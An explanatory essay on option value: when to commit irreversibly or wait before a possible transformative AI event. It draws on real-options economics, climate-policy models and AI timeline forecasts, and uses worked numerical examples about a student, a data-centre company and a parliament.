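# Whether to commit now or keep options open before a possible transformative event

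## What option value is and when it exists

Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with better information, rather than now or never. Economists have developed the idea since the 1970s, in studies of wild land preservation and business investment. It applies to any irreversible commitment, meaning one whose cost nobody can recover, or whose effects nobody can undo, except at great expense. Such commitments are harder to judge when a transformative event is possible, meaning an event that would change the value of most long-term plans. The usual example is the arrival of AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and informed people disagree about whether and when it will come.

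Suppose an eighteen-year-old has a place on a six-year course that leads to one profession. If AI does most of that profession's work by the time she graduates, she will not get back the fees or the years. Or suppose a company is considering a data centre that will pay for itself over fifteen years if demand for computing holds up, and will stand half empty if it does not. Or suppose a parliament is considering a bill to license the developers of large AI systems. Once the bill passes, firms and regulators will adapt to its definitions, which in five years may describe systems that nobody builds.

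The ordinary advice in each case is to commit if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Business schools teach this as the net present value (NPV) rule, which is to go ahead if the total of all expected receipts and outlays is positive after each is converted to its value today at some interest rate. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, objects that anyone who follows the rule compares acting today with never acting. The student could start next year, and the company could buy the land without building yet. The proper comparison is between acting today and waiting, then perhaps acting later.

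Debates over such decisions tend to set an urgency argument, that one must commit now because the chance will soon be gone, against a wait-and-see argument, that one should not act until the evidence is clearer. Which is right depends on what one would learn by waiting and on the cost of delay, meaning the benefits forgone in the meantime and the chance that the opportunity lapses. That cost depends on the event's arrival rate (the probability that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened before) and on rivals. The risk that a rival moves first and takes the benefits is a reason for preemption, or committing early. Parties who cannot agree on probabilities, or on a model that would yield them, face deep uncertainty. There are also options between committing and doing nothing. Capacity building is spending now on skills, information or powers that make later action possible, without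 yet taking that action. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed action.

### The widget factory

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) illustrates the arithmetic with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. The firm cannot recover the $800. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%.

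If the firm builds now, it sells one widget immediately for 100 and expects to sell one every later year, forever, at an average price of 100. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those sales are worth 1,100 today. Subtracting the cost of 800 leaves a net value of 300, so the ordinary rule is to build.

If the firm waits a year, it knows the price before it spends anything. At a price of 150 the factory is worth 1,650, so the firm builds it and gains 850. At a price of 50 the factory is worth 550, so the firm doesn't build it. The expected gain is half of 850, or 425, and because it comes a year from now, it is worth 425/1.1, or 386, today. Waiting is better than building now by 86, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

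The gain of 86 from waiting has three parts. The firm loses the first year's sale, which is 100. It keeps its 800 for another year, which saves interest worth 73 today. It also avoids paying 800 for a factory worth 550. That loss of 250 would come a year from now with probability one half, so avoiding it is worth 114 today. Allowing for rounding, 73 plus 114 less 100 is 86.

The size of the gain in the good case doesn't affect that calculation. Raising the high price from 150 to 200 adds 250 to the value of each plan, so waiting is still ahead by 86. A larger gain is therefore no reason to invest now, as long as the firm can still get it after waiting. The advantage of waiting depends on how much the firm would lose if it were stuck with the factory in the bad case.

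Pindyck also counts the lost opportunity to invest later as a cost. A firm that builds today gives up that opportunity, which is worth 386, so the full cost of building is 800 plus 386, or 1,186, more than the factory's value of 1,100. Waiting is better even though the firm in the example does not mind risk, and Pindyck shows that a firm able to insure itself against price changes on a futures market would still do better to wait.

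Waiting is not always better. If the firm had to build today or never, it should build, since 300 is better than nothing. It should also build today if the factory cost less than 642 or the chance of a price rise were above 0.88, because the sale lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake. If the chance that the opportunity would disappear within the year were more than about 22 per cent, the value of waiting would fall from 386 to below 300, and the firm should build at once.

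### The three conditions

Option value of this sort needs an irreversible act, an uncertain payoff, and information that arrives in time to be used. Take away any one and learning stops being a reason to wait. The factory shows this, with all values in today's dollars:

| The factory at a cost of 800 | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As Pindyck describes it | 300 | 386 |
| The firm can resell it next year for 800 | 414 | 386 |
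| The price is certain to stay at 100 | 300 | 273 |
| The price moves, but the firm must place its order before it knows which way | 300 | 273 |

With a guaranteed resale price, the firm still profits from the news about widgets but doesn't need to wait for it, because it can build now and sell if the price falls. The guarantee is worth 114, the same as the avoided mistake. Real assets rarely come with such a guarantee. Pindyck observes in the 2005 paper that a steel mill can be sold, but when steel prices are low, every other steel company will also think it a poor investment. Most investments are partly recoverable, and doing nothing can also have irreversible effects.

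If the price is certain, the firm learns nothing by waiting and only loses a year of profit. The last row matters most for arguments about AI. The uncertainty is as large as ever, but it gives no reason to wait because the answer comes too late. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, also says that delay gains nothing if no one can resolve the ignorance. So "the future is very uncertain" is a poor argument for waiting without a further claim about what the decision-maker will know next year.

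The information must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the widget price will go to 120 or 80 instead of 150 or 50. The factory is worth at least 880 either way, so the firm would build in both cases, and learning the price first would be worth nothing to it.

The argument for waiting also assumes that waiting brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) make this assumption explicit in *Option Value*. Their example is a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might yield a perennial crop. Botanists learn about the plant by searching and by research, not by clearing the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which a decision-maker can get new information only by committing, as with the release of genetically modified organisms, and shows that the argument for waiting can then disappear.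 Pindyck makes a similar point about research programmes, where a firm may discover the cost of finishing only by starting. If it can learn instead from other firms' programmes, it has a reason to wait, but so do they, and perhaps nobody starts.

These tests give different results for the student, the company and the parliament. The student cannot get her years back and her payoff is uncertain, so her case for deferring depends on whether she would learn anything about the profession in a year that she does not know now. If forecasts of AI's arrival are as wide next year as this year, she loses a year's salary and gains nothing by waiting. The company can watch rents, chip prices and customers' orders each quarter, and it probably has the best case for waiting of the three, provided that no rival takes the site. The parliament may get much of its useful evidence only after passing a law,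 such as what developers disclose when they must and which definitions survive a legal challenge.

### Two quantities with one name

Two groups of economists have measured the value of keeping options open in different ways. The environmental group's measure, quasi-option value, is the value of learning to someone who waits. This work began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which found that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat when its environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. Claude Henry published a related argument the same year, and Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) worked out how quasi-option value relates to the value of information. The investment group's measure, from Avinash Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), is the net gain from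 being able to wait, after subtracting what one could have had by acting at once.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets the two side by side in a model with two periods. Write x₁ = 1 if the decision-maker commits in the first period and x₁ = 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for the second period. Irreversibility means that x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Something unknown, θ, becomes known between the periods; in the factory it is the price. Committing now has the value V(1), and later news cannot alter that value since no choice remains. The value of not committing now depends on what the decision-maker can do afterwards:

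- Vˡ(0) is the value if she learns θ and then chooses whether to commit in the second period.
- Vᵖ(0) is the value if she can still commit in the second period but has only today's information.
- Vⁿ(0) is the value if she never commits.

Vˡ(0) is the average value she gets with learning, when she can pick the best action for each possible θ. Vᵖ(0) is the value without learning, when she must pick the one action that is best on average over θ. Vˡ(0) can never be lower than Vᵖ(0), so learning never has negative value. Traeger's definitions follow, applied to the factory at Pindyck's cost of 800 and at a lower cost of 600, with figures rounded.

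| Quantity | Definition | Cost 800 | Cost 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | 300 | 500 |
| Simple option value: being able to act later, without learning | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | 273 | 455 |
| Quasi-option value: learning, if one waits | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | 114 | 23 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | the larger of V(1) and Vˡ(0), less the larger of V(1) and Vⁿ(0) | 86 | 0 |

Traeger's rule is to commit now only if net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. If building costs 800, that sum is 386 and net present value is 300, so the firm waits. If building costs 600, the sum is 477 and net present value is 500, so the firm builds.

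In the right-hand column, quasi-option value is still positive, but waiting is a mistake. The claim that "there is option value in holding off" may mean only that one would learn something useful by waiting, which is true of almost any decision and does little to settle whether to wait. If the claim refers to the Dixit-Pindyck value, and that value is positive, then one should wait. Traeger's second example makes the same point with time in place of cost. A project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Acting now is worth 1. Waiting and learning is worth 1.5d, where d is today's value of one unit received next period. The learning always has some value, but waiting is better only if d is above two-thirds.

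Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, offered a proof that the two values are the same, which would allow environmental economists to use results from finance. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found the proof faulty. Its last step cancels terms that would be equal only if the best plan were the same with and without learning. The factory example does not meet this condition, because the firm with a cost of 800 should build now if it cannot learn and wait if it can. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the value of new information and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting a year later on the same knowledge. For the factory, these are 114 and −27, which add up to the earlier 86 apart from rounding.

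The OECD's chapter repeats the confusion even though it cites Traeger for the distinction. Its formula for quasi-option value is in effect the Dixit-Pindyck measure, and its conclusion treats the two as one. It also distinguishes a third use of "option value" in environmental economics, for the difference between what people would pay in advance for something uncertain and the benefit they can expect from it. This difference arises from risk aversion, can be negative, and has nothing to do with learning.

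*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger accepts that the Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler decision rule, but prefers quasi-option value and the measure paired with it for seeing the trade-off, because they separate what one would learn from what one would lose by acting late. This separation is useful in arguments about AI, since people who disagree about waiting may agree about one term and not the other. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, describes the same two parts in everyday words, saying that delay can be better only if one expects to decide with more information later or expects the act itself to become more valuable.

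Neither quantity is an extra benefit to add to the others. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, which says that anyone who has already worked out the best plan, with waiting as one of the options, has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. The size of quasi-option value is also easy to exaggerate. Fisher and Hanemann put it at 0.328 billion dollars in their partly hypothetical maize case, a real hurdle for a developer but small beside the 3.1 billion they expected from future development. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, Bulte and colleagues found that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Hanemann adds that some of the results need changing when the choice is how much to develop instead of whether to develop, as it is in many decisions about AI.

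### How far benefits must exceed costs

The factory example makes the simplifying but unrealistic assumption that uncertainty disappears after one year. Pindyck's 1990 paper also works through a model by McDonald and Siegel (1986) in which uncertainty never disappears. The value V of the finished project fluctuates continuously and unpredictably, as a share price does, and the firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost I at any moment to receive the project. Because news keeps arriving, the firm needs a level V* at which to stop waiting and invest.

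In this model the right to invest is worth aVᵝ, where a is a constant and β is a number greater than 1. Two conditions fix V*. At that level the firm must be indifferent between keeping the right and using it, so aV*ᵝ = V* − I. The two sides must also have the same slope there, or the firm would gain by investing a little earlier or later, so βaV*ᵝ⁻¹ = 1. Multiply the second equation by V* and put the first into it, and the result is β(V* − I) = V*, or

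V* = I·β/(β − 1).

Since β/(β − 1) is always above 1, the project must be worth more than it costs before the firm should invest, and β determines how much more. It is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0,

where r is the risk-free rate of interest and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate δ is the share of the project's value that its owner collects each year, and so the share that a waiting firm gives up. It is the cost of delay in this model.

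If a project costs 100, r and δ are both 4 per cent, and σ is 20 per cent, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and V* = 200. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At a value of 100, the ordinary rule's threshold, investing would bring no net gain and would give up a right to invest later that is worth 25. With volatility at 30 per cent, the threshold rises to about 276 (Pindyck's 2005 paper has 272). With volatility at 20 per cent and the payout rate doubled to 8 per cent, it falls to 139. As the payout rate grows without limit, the threshold approaches the ordinary rule's 100.

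More uncertainty makes the right to invest more valuable but makes investment itself less common. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to develop the oil, while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen, and the companies were less sure of future prices.

The formula is harder to apply to a transformative event. Finding the right discount rate requires a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, and Pindyck concedes that an entirely new product may have none, in which case theory does not determine the correct rate. The formula also assumes that V moves in small steps, whose volatility one can estimate from past prices. The arrival of transformative AI would be a single jump that might multiply the value of a data centre or wipe out the value of a degree, and nobody can estimate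 its size or date from past prices. The factor of two was calculated for a project with 20 per cent volatility and a 4 per cent payout, and it would be a mistake to use it as a rule of thumb for AI.

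## Finding what cannot be undone, on both sides

The widget firm that waited lost a year's sales and could still build, but waiting often has effects that nobody can undo. The first step in a decision is therefore to list the effects of acting that would be hard or impossible to undo, then list those of not acting, and note what undoing each one would take. People in a hurry tend to leave the first list short, and people who prefer to wait tend to forget the second.

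Economists have studied this problem most closely for climate policy. If a government makes power companies replace their coal plants, that money can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. If it waits, greenhouse gases build up. Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes the money as a sunk cost of acting and the lasting damage avoided as a "sunk benefit". Ignoring the sunk cost biases an analysis towards acting now, and ignoring the sunk benefit biases it towards waiting.

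Waiting to cut emissions can also lead to spending that cannot be recovered, because companies keep building coal-fired power stations. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2019) found in *To Build or Not to Build?* that a policy to cut emissions discourages this investment, which makes emissions fall further in the short term.

### What the climate models found

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. In an earlier model of his, which Pindyck summarises, the pollutant never decays and society learns more about the damage between the first period and the second. If pollution control involves no sunk costs, faster learning means that society should emit less in the first period. If some of the costs are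 sunk, uncertainty could justify emitting either more or less. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) still describes the combined effect as ambiguous.

Even without sunk costs, the theory gives less support to early action than many economists had assumed. They thought the prospect of learning more about the damage was a reason to cut emissions further now. In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out some conditions that would guarantee this, but *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet them.

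The result can fail because gas in the air limits later choices only if people would want to remove it faster than it decays. If bad news in ten years would lead them to halve their emissions, they can make up for today's excess by cutting a little more than half. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* states that irreversible warming adds an option value to early action as long as there is some chance that people will want to remove gas and be unable to. The same test applies to anything on either list, since an effect's permanence is a reason to hurry or to wait only if someone might later want to undo it.

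Pindyck's 1998 paper gives a numerical example of the choice. A pollutant enters the air at 300,000 tons a year, and 2 per cent of the stock decays each year. Stopping the emissions costs $2 billion, which cannot be recovered. Each ton in the air now does $20 of damage a year, and that figure has a volatility of 20 per cent. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the ordinary rule is to act once the damage reaches $16 a ton. Allowing for the option to wait raises that threshold to $32. The investment threshold in the McDonald and Siegel model doubles in the same way, because the formula is the same. At $20 a ton, stopping now would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the right to stop later is worth $0.78 billion.

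If the pollutant never decayed, the ordinary threshold would fall to about $11 and the threshold that accounts for uncertainty to about $21. More lasting damage is therefore a reason to act sooner, but uncertainty still roughly doubles the threshold. Pindyck argues that this is because adopting the policy commits society to the cost of a permanent reduction in emissions, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more gas. He concedes that assuming all the costs are sunk may be extreme. His argument also depends on damage building up smoothly. If one more year's gas could start the collapse of an ice sheet, waiting a little longer might do as much irreversible harm as waiting for decades.

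The answer also depends on what is uncertain. In another version of the model, Pindyck makes the amount of pollutant in the air uncertain, with random changes whose size does not depend on that amount. More uncertainty is again a reason to wait. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, let the random changes grow with the amount of pollutant. They found that a little uncertainty could move the threshold in either direction, and that with enough uncertainty society should cut emissions at once.

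The difference comes from expected damage. In Pindyck's version, the random changes raise expected damage by the same amount whether or not society cuts emissions, so they add nothing to the benefit of cutting. In Saphores and Carr's version, a larger stock fluctuates more, and the expected damage from continuing to pollute grows without limit while the cost of cutting stays the same. Pindyck wrote in a footnote that his basic results would still hold if the changes were proportional to the stock. Saphores and Carr used that process in one of their two models, and his results did not hold at high uncertainty.

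Narain and Fisher found that the build-up of greenhouse gas affected the best level of emissions more than sunk investment did, a result they call somewhat at odds with earlier findings. But nobody in their model can act on new information, so it leaves out the main reason to wait. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which favours faster cuts under a rule for decisions without agreed probabilities, has the same limitation.

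*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) does include learning. If people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, waiting can be best. If they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, they should act early. The paper adds that studies with realistic numbers typically favour a carbon tax soon. Economists therefore have a rough answer on climate, but it relies on measurements of warming and its costs, which do not carry over to AI.

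The comparison still applies here between what committing would make irreversible and what another year of waiting would. A parliament that takes another year to license AI developers allows another year of new systems into use. If it can still regulate those systems later, the delay resembles a year's emissions in Pindyck's model. If one of them might do harm that no later law could repair, the delay is more like the last year before the ice sheet collapses.

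### When a project takes years

A power station or a medical degree takes years to complete, so a person who waits for good news before starting gets the benefit years after the news. The analysis so far has left out this delay. *Investment Lags*, a 1996 paper by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, showed that such delays can make uncertainty a reason to start sooner.

For example, suppose the widget factory takes a year to build. The firm pays 100 to start and 700 a year later to finish, and it can abandon the project after the first payment. As before, next year's widget price will last forever, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm starts now, it will know the price before it has to pay the 700. If it waits to learn the price before starting, the factory will open a year later.

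| Next year's price | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 100 | 264 | 240 |
| 150 or 50, equally likely | 332 | 347 |
| 200 or 0, equally likely | 582 | 574 |

If the price is certain, the firm has nothing to learn by waiting, so it starts now. With moderate uncertainty it waits, to avoid wasting 100 on a factory it may abandon. With more uncertainty it again starts now, because the most it can lose by starting is still 100, but the sale it misses by opening late in the good case has risen from 150 to 200. The differences are small, and they depend on the firm's freedom to stop. If it had to pay the whole 800 at the start, waiting would be better at both levels of uncertainty. Waiting would be worth 318 at the moderate level and 545 at the higher one, compared with 200 for starting now at either level.

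Later work supports the 1996 paper's general result more than its figures. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) reports an error that affected all the paper's numerical results, and argues that some of its conclusions need changing. But *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) changes the model so that it can be solved exactly, and finds much the same pattern. When the delay is short, uncertainty discourages investment. When the delay is long enough, investment rises with uncertainty up to a point and then falls, and a longer delay widens the range over which it rises.

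Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, studied a firm that, like an electricity company, has to meet uncertain demand. If a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty made the firm build later and bigger. If it took eight years, more uncertainty had a much weaker effect, making the firm build slightly earlier and smaller.

The eighteen-year-old with a place on a six-year course is in a similar position. If she waits a year to see whether the profession survives, and it does, she will qualify a year later. If she starts and then learns that it won't survive, she can leave, having lost a year and its fees. So starting is a smaller commitment than six years of fees suggest, provided she would leave.

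### Spending that creates an option

The first payment of 100 buys the firm the right to have a factory next year for another 700. Paying the whole 800 at once uses up the firm's right to decide later. Both payments are irreversible, but anyone who argues against "irreversible commitments" without distinguishing between them will rule out some of the cheapest ways of staying flexible. Training staff and reserving a site are like the first payment, as were the offshore leases that oil companies bought in the 1980s.

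*A model of sequential investment* (1998) describes a firm that builds in two stages and can pause between them. If the stages take long enough and prices are uncertain enough, the firm may begin at a price that would not justify continuing to the second stage. The paper calls this exploratory investment.

Governments can also make an act easier to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may allow more flexibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* mentions pilots, smaller versions of a risky act that bring less benefit but are safer or easier to undo. Pilots also show how reversible the full version would be.

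Some spending creates one option and weakens another. A government that hires inspectors before deciding whether to pass a licensing law can enforce the law sooner if it passes, but it will also have employees whose jobs depend on the law, which makes the law a little harder to reject. Such options also lapse as trained people leave and site reservations expire, so the cost of keeping them belongs on the list too.

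### Preserving options as a reason not to act

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members often appeal to option value when they argue for caution. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, apply the idea to the movement itself. Their examples of decisions that may be hard to reverse include making its brand explicitly political and growing large. A movement that has taken sides in party politics will have trouble persuading people that it is neutral again, and one that has recruited thousands of members can't easily send them away.

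According to the later post on nuances, the argument is sound but people often apply it too simply. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and depends on how much of an action's effect would remain if one came to regret it and changed course. For example, if campaigners persuade politicians to pay attention to an issue, then decide this was a mistake and stop, the politicians may gradually lose interest. Or the issue may have been going to become prominent anyway, in which case the campaign only made that happen sooner. According to the post, this kind of fading will probably matter more than deliberate attempts at reversal, which are hard and would sometimes involve misleading people.

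Delay also causes losses. Campaigners who start later have fewer years in which their work can matter, and they may miss the one moment when a law could have passed. The post's author adds that Schubert and Garfinkel had already made these qualifications, and suspects that the qualifications would often leave the decision unchanged. They are still worth making, because "preserve options" sounds like a reason to wait even when waiting closes more options than it keeps. For example, while a movement stays small to keep its options open, another group may take up the subject and set the terms of the debate.

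### Who will hold the option

The value of an option depends on what its later holder will do with it. If the widget firm's next manager would build whatever the price of widgets, the value of the right to wait would fall from 386 to 273, below the 300 from building now.

The person who decides now will usually also decide later, but over long periods someone else will. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* considers whether today's efforts to help wild animals should be reversible. We might want our descendants to be able to change our decisions if they understand nature better than we do, but we might not if they have worse values.

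According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on option value, effective altruists have also used the idea to argue for reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. Extinction is irreversible, so preventing it lets later generations choose what to do with the future. The argument is meant to persuade even people who fear that the future will be bad, since our descendants can find out whether it will be and change course.

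Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a good future worth 40 or a bad one worth −100, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. If nobody can change course, survival is worth −30 on average. Now suppose that in the bad case there is a probability *q* that people would see what was wrong and bring the value up to 0. Survival is then worth 50*q* − 30 on average. Any chance of correction adds value, but a pessimist with these estimates would need *q* to be above 0.6 to consider survival better than extinction.

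There is good reason to think *q* is lower in bad futures than in good ones. A future may be bad because the people in charge have bad values or because nobody can remove them, and those are the people who would have to change course. The argument from options is therefore weakest for the pessimists it is supposed to convince, though our descendants will probably know more than we do, and nobody will be left to correct anything if humanity dies out. People who expect the future to be good on average don't need the argument, and there are other reasons to prevent extinction, starting with the lives of the people it would kill.

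### A table to fill in

The questions below apply to any decision of this kind. The entries are for the company from the introduction, which is choosing between building a data centre now and waiting a year. In this example, the company has found a site but not bought it, and connecting the site to the power grid takes longer than constructing the building.

| Question | Build now | Hold off for a year |
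|---|---|---|
| What becomes hard to undo? | Most of the construction cost | Losing the site, if a rival buys it, and a year's place in the queue for power |
| What would undoing it cost? | A sale at a loss, probably a heavy one, since demand would have fallen for other buyers too | A worse or dearer site and a later opening |
| Does the effect fade by itself? | Partly: the company can stop replacing old chips, but it still has the building | Partly: customers who sign with a rival may return when their contracts end |
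| Can the company stop partway? | Yes, if it builds one hall at a time | Yes, it can start in any month, but will open that much later |
| What cheap step would keep the choice open? | Build one hall and leave room for more | Buy the land and apply for the power connection |
| Who decides later, and would they use the choice? | Managers, who may be slow to close a building they argued for | The board, if it has agreed what level of orders would make it build |

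## Estimating what waiting teaches and what it costs

A company that fills in such a table knows what it might lose by building or by waiting. To choose, it must also estimate how much a year's evidence would improve its decision and how likely the opportunity is to lapse within that year. Rough estimates are often enough, because they only have to fall on the correct side of the decision's break-even point.

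### What a year's study is worth

Suppose a commitment gains 250 with probability 0.7 and permanently loses 250 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 175 − 75 = 100, so a person who had to decide now or never would commit.

Suppose instead that she can spend a year on a study that reveals for certain how the commitment will turn out. She then commits only if it will gain, so the expected value is 0.7 × 250, or 175, before accounting for the delay. The study adds 75, the expected loss she avoids.

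Most studies make mistakes. If hers gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever way the truth lies, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Study result is good | Study result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment would gain 250 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Commitment would lose 250 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

If the study's result is good, she commits, which contributes 0.56 × 250 − 0.06 × 250 = 125. If the result is bad, committing would contribute 0.14 × 250 − 0.24 × 250 = −25, so she stays out. The study raises the value of her position from 100 to 125.

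If the study is right only 70 per cent of the time, a bad result leaves her with even odds, down from 70 per cent. Committing would then have an expected value of zero, so she has no reason to change her mind. Her position is worth 100 with or without the study, so the study is worthless. For any accuracy *a* of 0.7 or more, the position is worth 250 × (*a* − 0.3), so each percentage point above 70 adds 2.5.

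The figure of 70 comes from her starting confidence. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a study can change someone's decision only if it is right more often than they expect to be without it. A person who began with even odds would value committing today at zero, and the 70 per cent study would be worth 50 to her. People who are nearly undecided therefore gain the most from waiting, and confident people need better evidence to justify it.

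### When the event ends the opportunity

Now suppose that the transformative event, if it arrives during the year, closes the opportunity for anyone who has not yet committed. Write *h* for the yearly arrival rate. At 5 per cent interest, waiting for the perfect study is worth (1 − *h*) × 175/1.05 today. This is more than 100 as long as *h* is below 40 per cent. The same calculation gives a break-even rate for each level of accuracy:

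| How often the study is right | Value of the position after the study | Value today if the opportunity cannot lapse | Waiting is better if the yearly arrival rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 175 | 167 | 40% |
| 90% | 150 | 143 | 30% |
| 80% | 125 | 119 | 16% |
| 74% | 110 | 105 | 4.5% |
| 70% | 100 | 95 | never |

The break-even arrival rate is very sensitive to the accuracy of the evidence. If accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent, the rate falls by more than two-thirds. At 70 per cent, waiting is a mistake whether the event is imminent or a century away, because the interest alone outweighs the benefit of waiting.

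Benefits missed while waiting lower the break-even rates further. If committing now also brought a benefit of 10 in the first year that a later start would miss, the break-even rate would fall from 40 to 34 per cent for the perfect study, and from 16 to less than 8 per cent for the 80 per cent study.

### When the event changes what a commitment is worth

Transformative AI might instead destroy the value of an existing commitment, such as the student's degree, or increase it, as with the company's data centre.

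A risk of destruction lowers the value of building the widget factory. Suppose the price is certain to stay at 100 until the event, and nobody buys widgets afterwards. The factory costs 800 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the event never comes, building has a net present value of 300. That value falls to 59 if the event has a 2.8 per cent chance of happening each year, and to zero if the chance is 3.75 per cent. At 5.6 per cent, the firm would expect to lose 95 by building.

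A high arrival rate is a reason not to build this factory at all, but a poor reason to build it a year later. If the rate stays the same, the firm will face the same odds next year and will have lost a year's sales. Waiting would help if the danger were about to pass. Suppose, for the commitment that gains or loses 250, that the event could come only this year and would turn any commitment already made into a loss of 250. Waiting would then be better once the chance of the event exceeded about 2 per cent, even with no study, because someone who waits can see whether the event has happened before committing.

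An event that raises the value of earlier commitments is a reason to commit sooner if it also prevents new ones. Suppose a commitment made beforehand is worth 500 if the event arrives this year, and nobody can make a new one afterwards. Committing now is then worth 100 + 400*h*, and the break-even arrival rate falls from 40 to 12 per cent for the perfect study and from 16 to under 4 per cent for the 80 per cent study. If people could still commit after the event, they would lose little by waiting for it.

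The same forecast can therefore give people reasons to act in opposite ways. A student who expects AI to do the work of her profession soon has less reason to enrol, but a parliament with the same expectation has more reason to pass its licensing law, if the law would be most valuable when powerful systems arrive and hardest to pass afterwards. Anyone who says that short timelines call for urgency needs to specify which of these effects they mean.

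### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the yearly chance is constant, a median *m* years away implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*) each year. The table gives this chance for three medians and applies it to the case in which the event ends the opportunity.

| Median | Yearly arrival rate | How often a one-year study must be right | Longest worthwhile wait for a perfect answer | Chance that the event comes within six years |
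|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 29% | 89.4% | 1.4 years | 88% |
| 12 years away | 5.6% | 74.5% | 5.3 years | 29% |
| 24 years away | 2.8% | 73.2% | 7.2 years | 16% |

Someone who expects the event in 12 years and someone who expects it in 24 should nearly always make the same choice about a one-year study, because they need almost the same accuracy from it. Their disagreement matters more for slow projects such as the student's six-year course. Someone who expects the event in two years can still justify waiting a year for a near-perfect answer, but not for the 80 per cent study.

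Delaying a study also reduces the value it adds. At 5.6 per cent, an instant answer would add 75 to the value of the position. A perfect one-year study adds 57 if she starts it now and 41 if she starts it a year later. Murto, who studied when firms should pay for information, describes the same trade-off. A firm that postpones a study also postpones its cost, but the answer may come after it would have helped most.

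### What the forecasters are forecasting

Current forecasts extend beyond both ends of the table's range. The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, if nobody deliberately slows development. They wrote this on 10 November 2026, so it implies a yearly rate of 31 to 60 per cent. At 31 per cent, waiting a year for a perfect answer would still be worthwhile, but at 60 per cent, nothing that someone could learn in a year would justify the wait.

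The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast falls in the middle. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He defines the event as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this kind of threshold because people would want their plans to produce results before it is reached.

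The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. For this survey, AGI meant a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 per cent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel would also have to agree that it existed.

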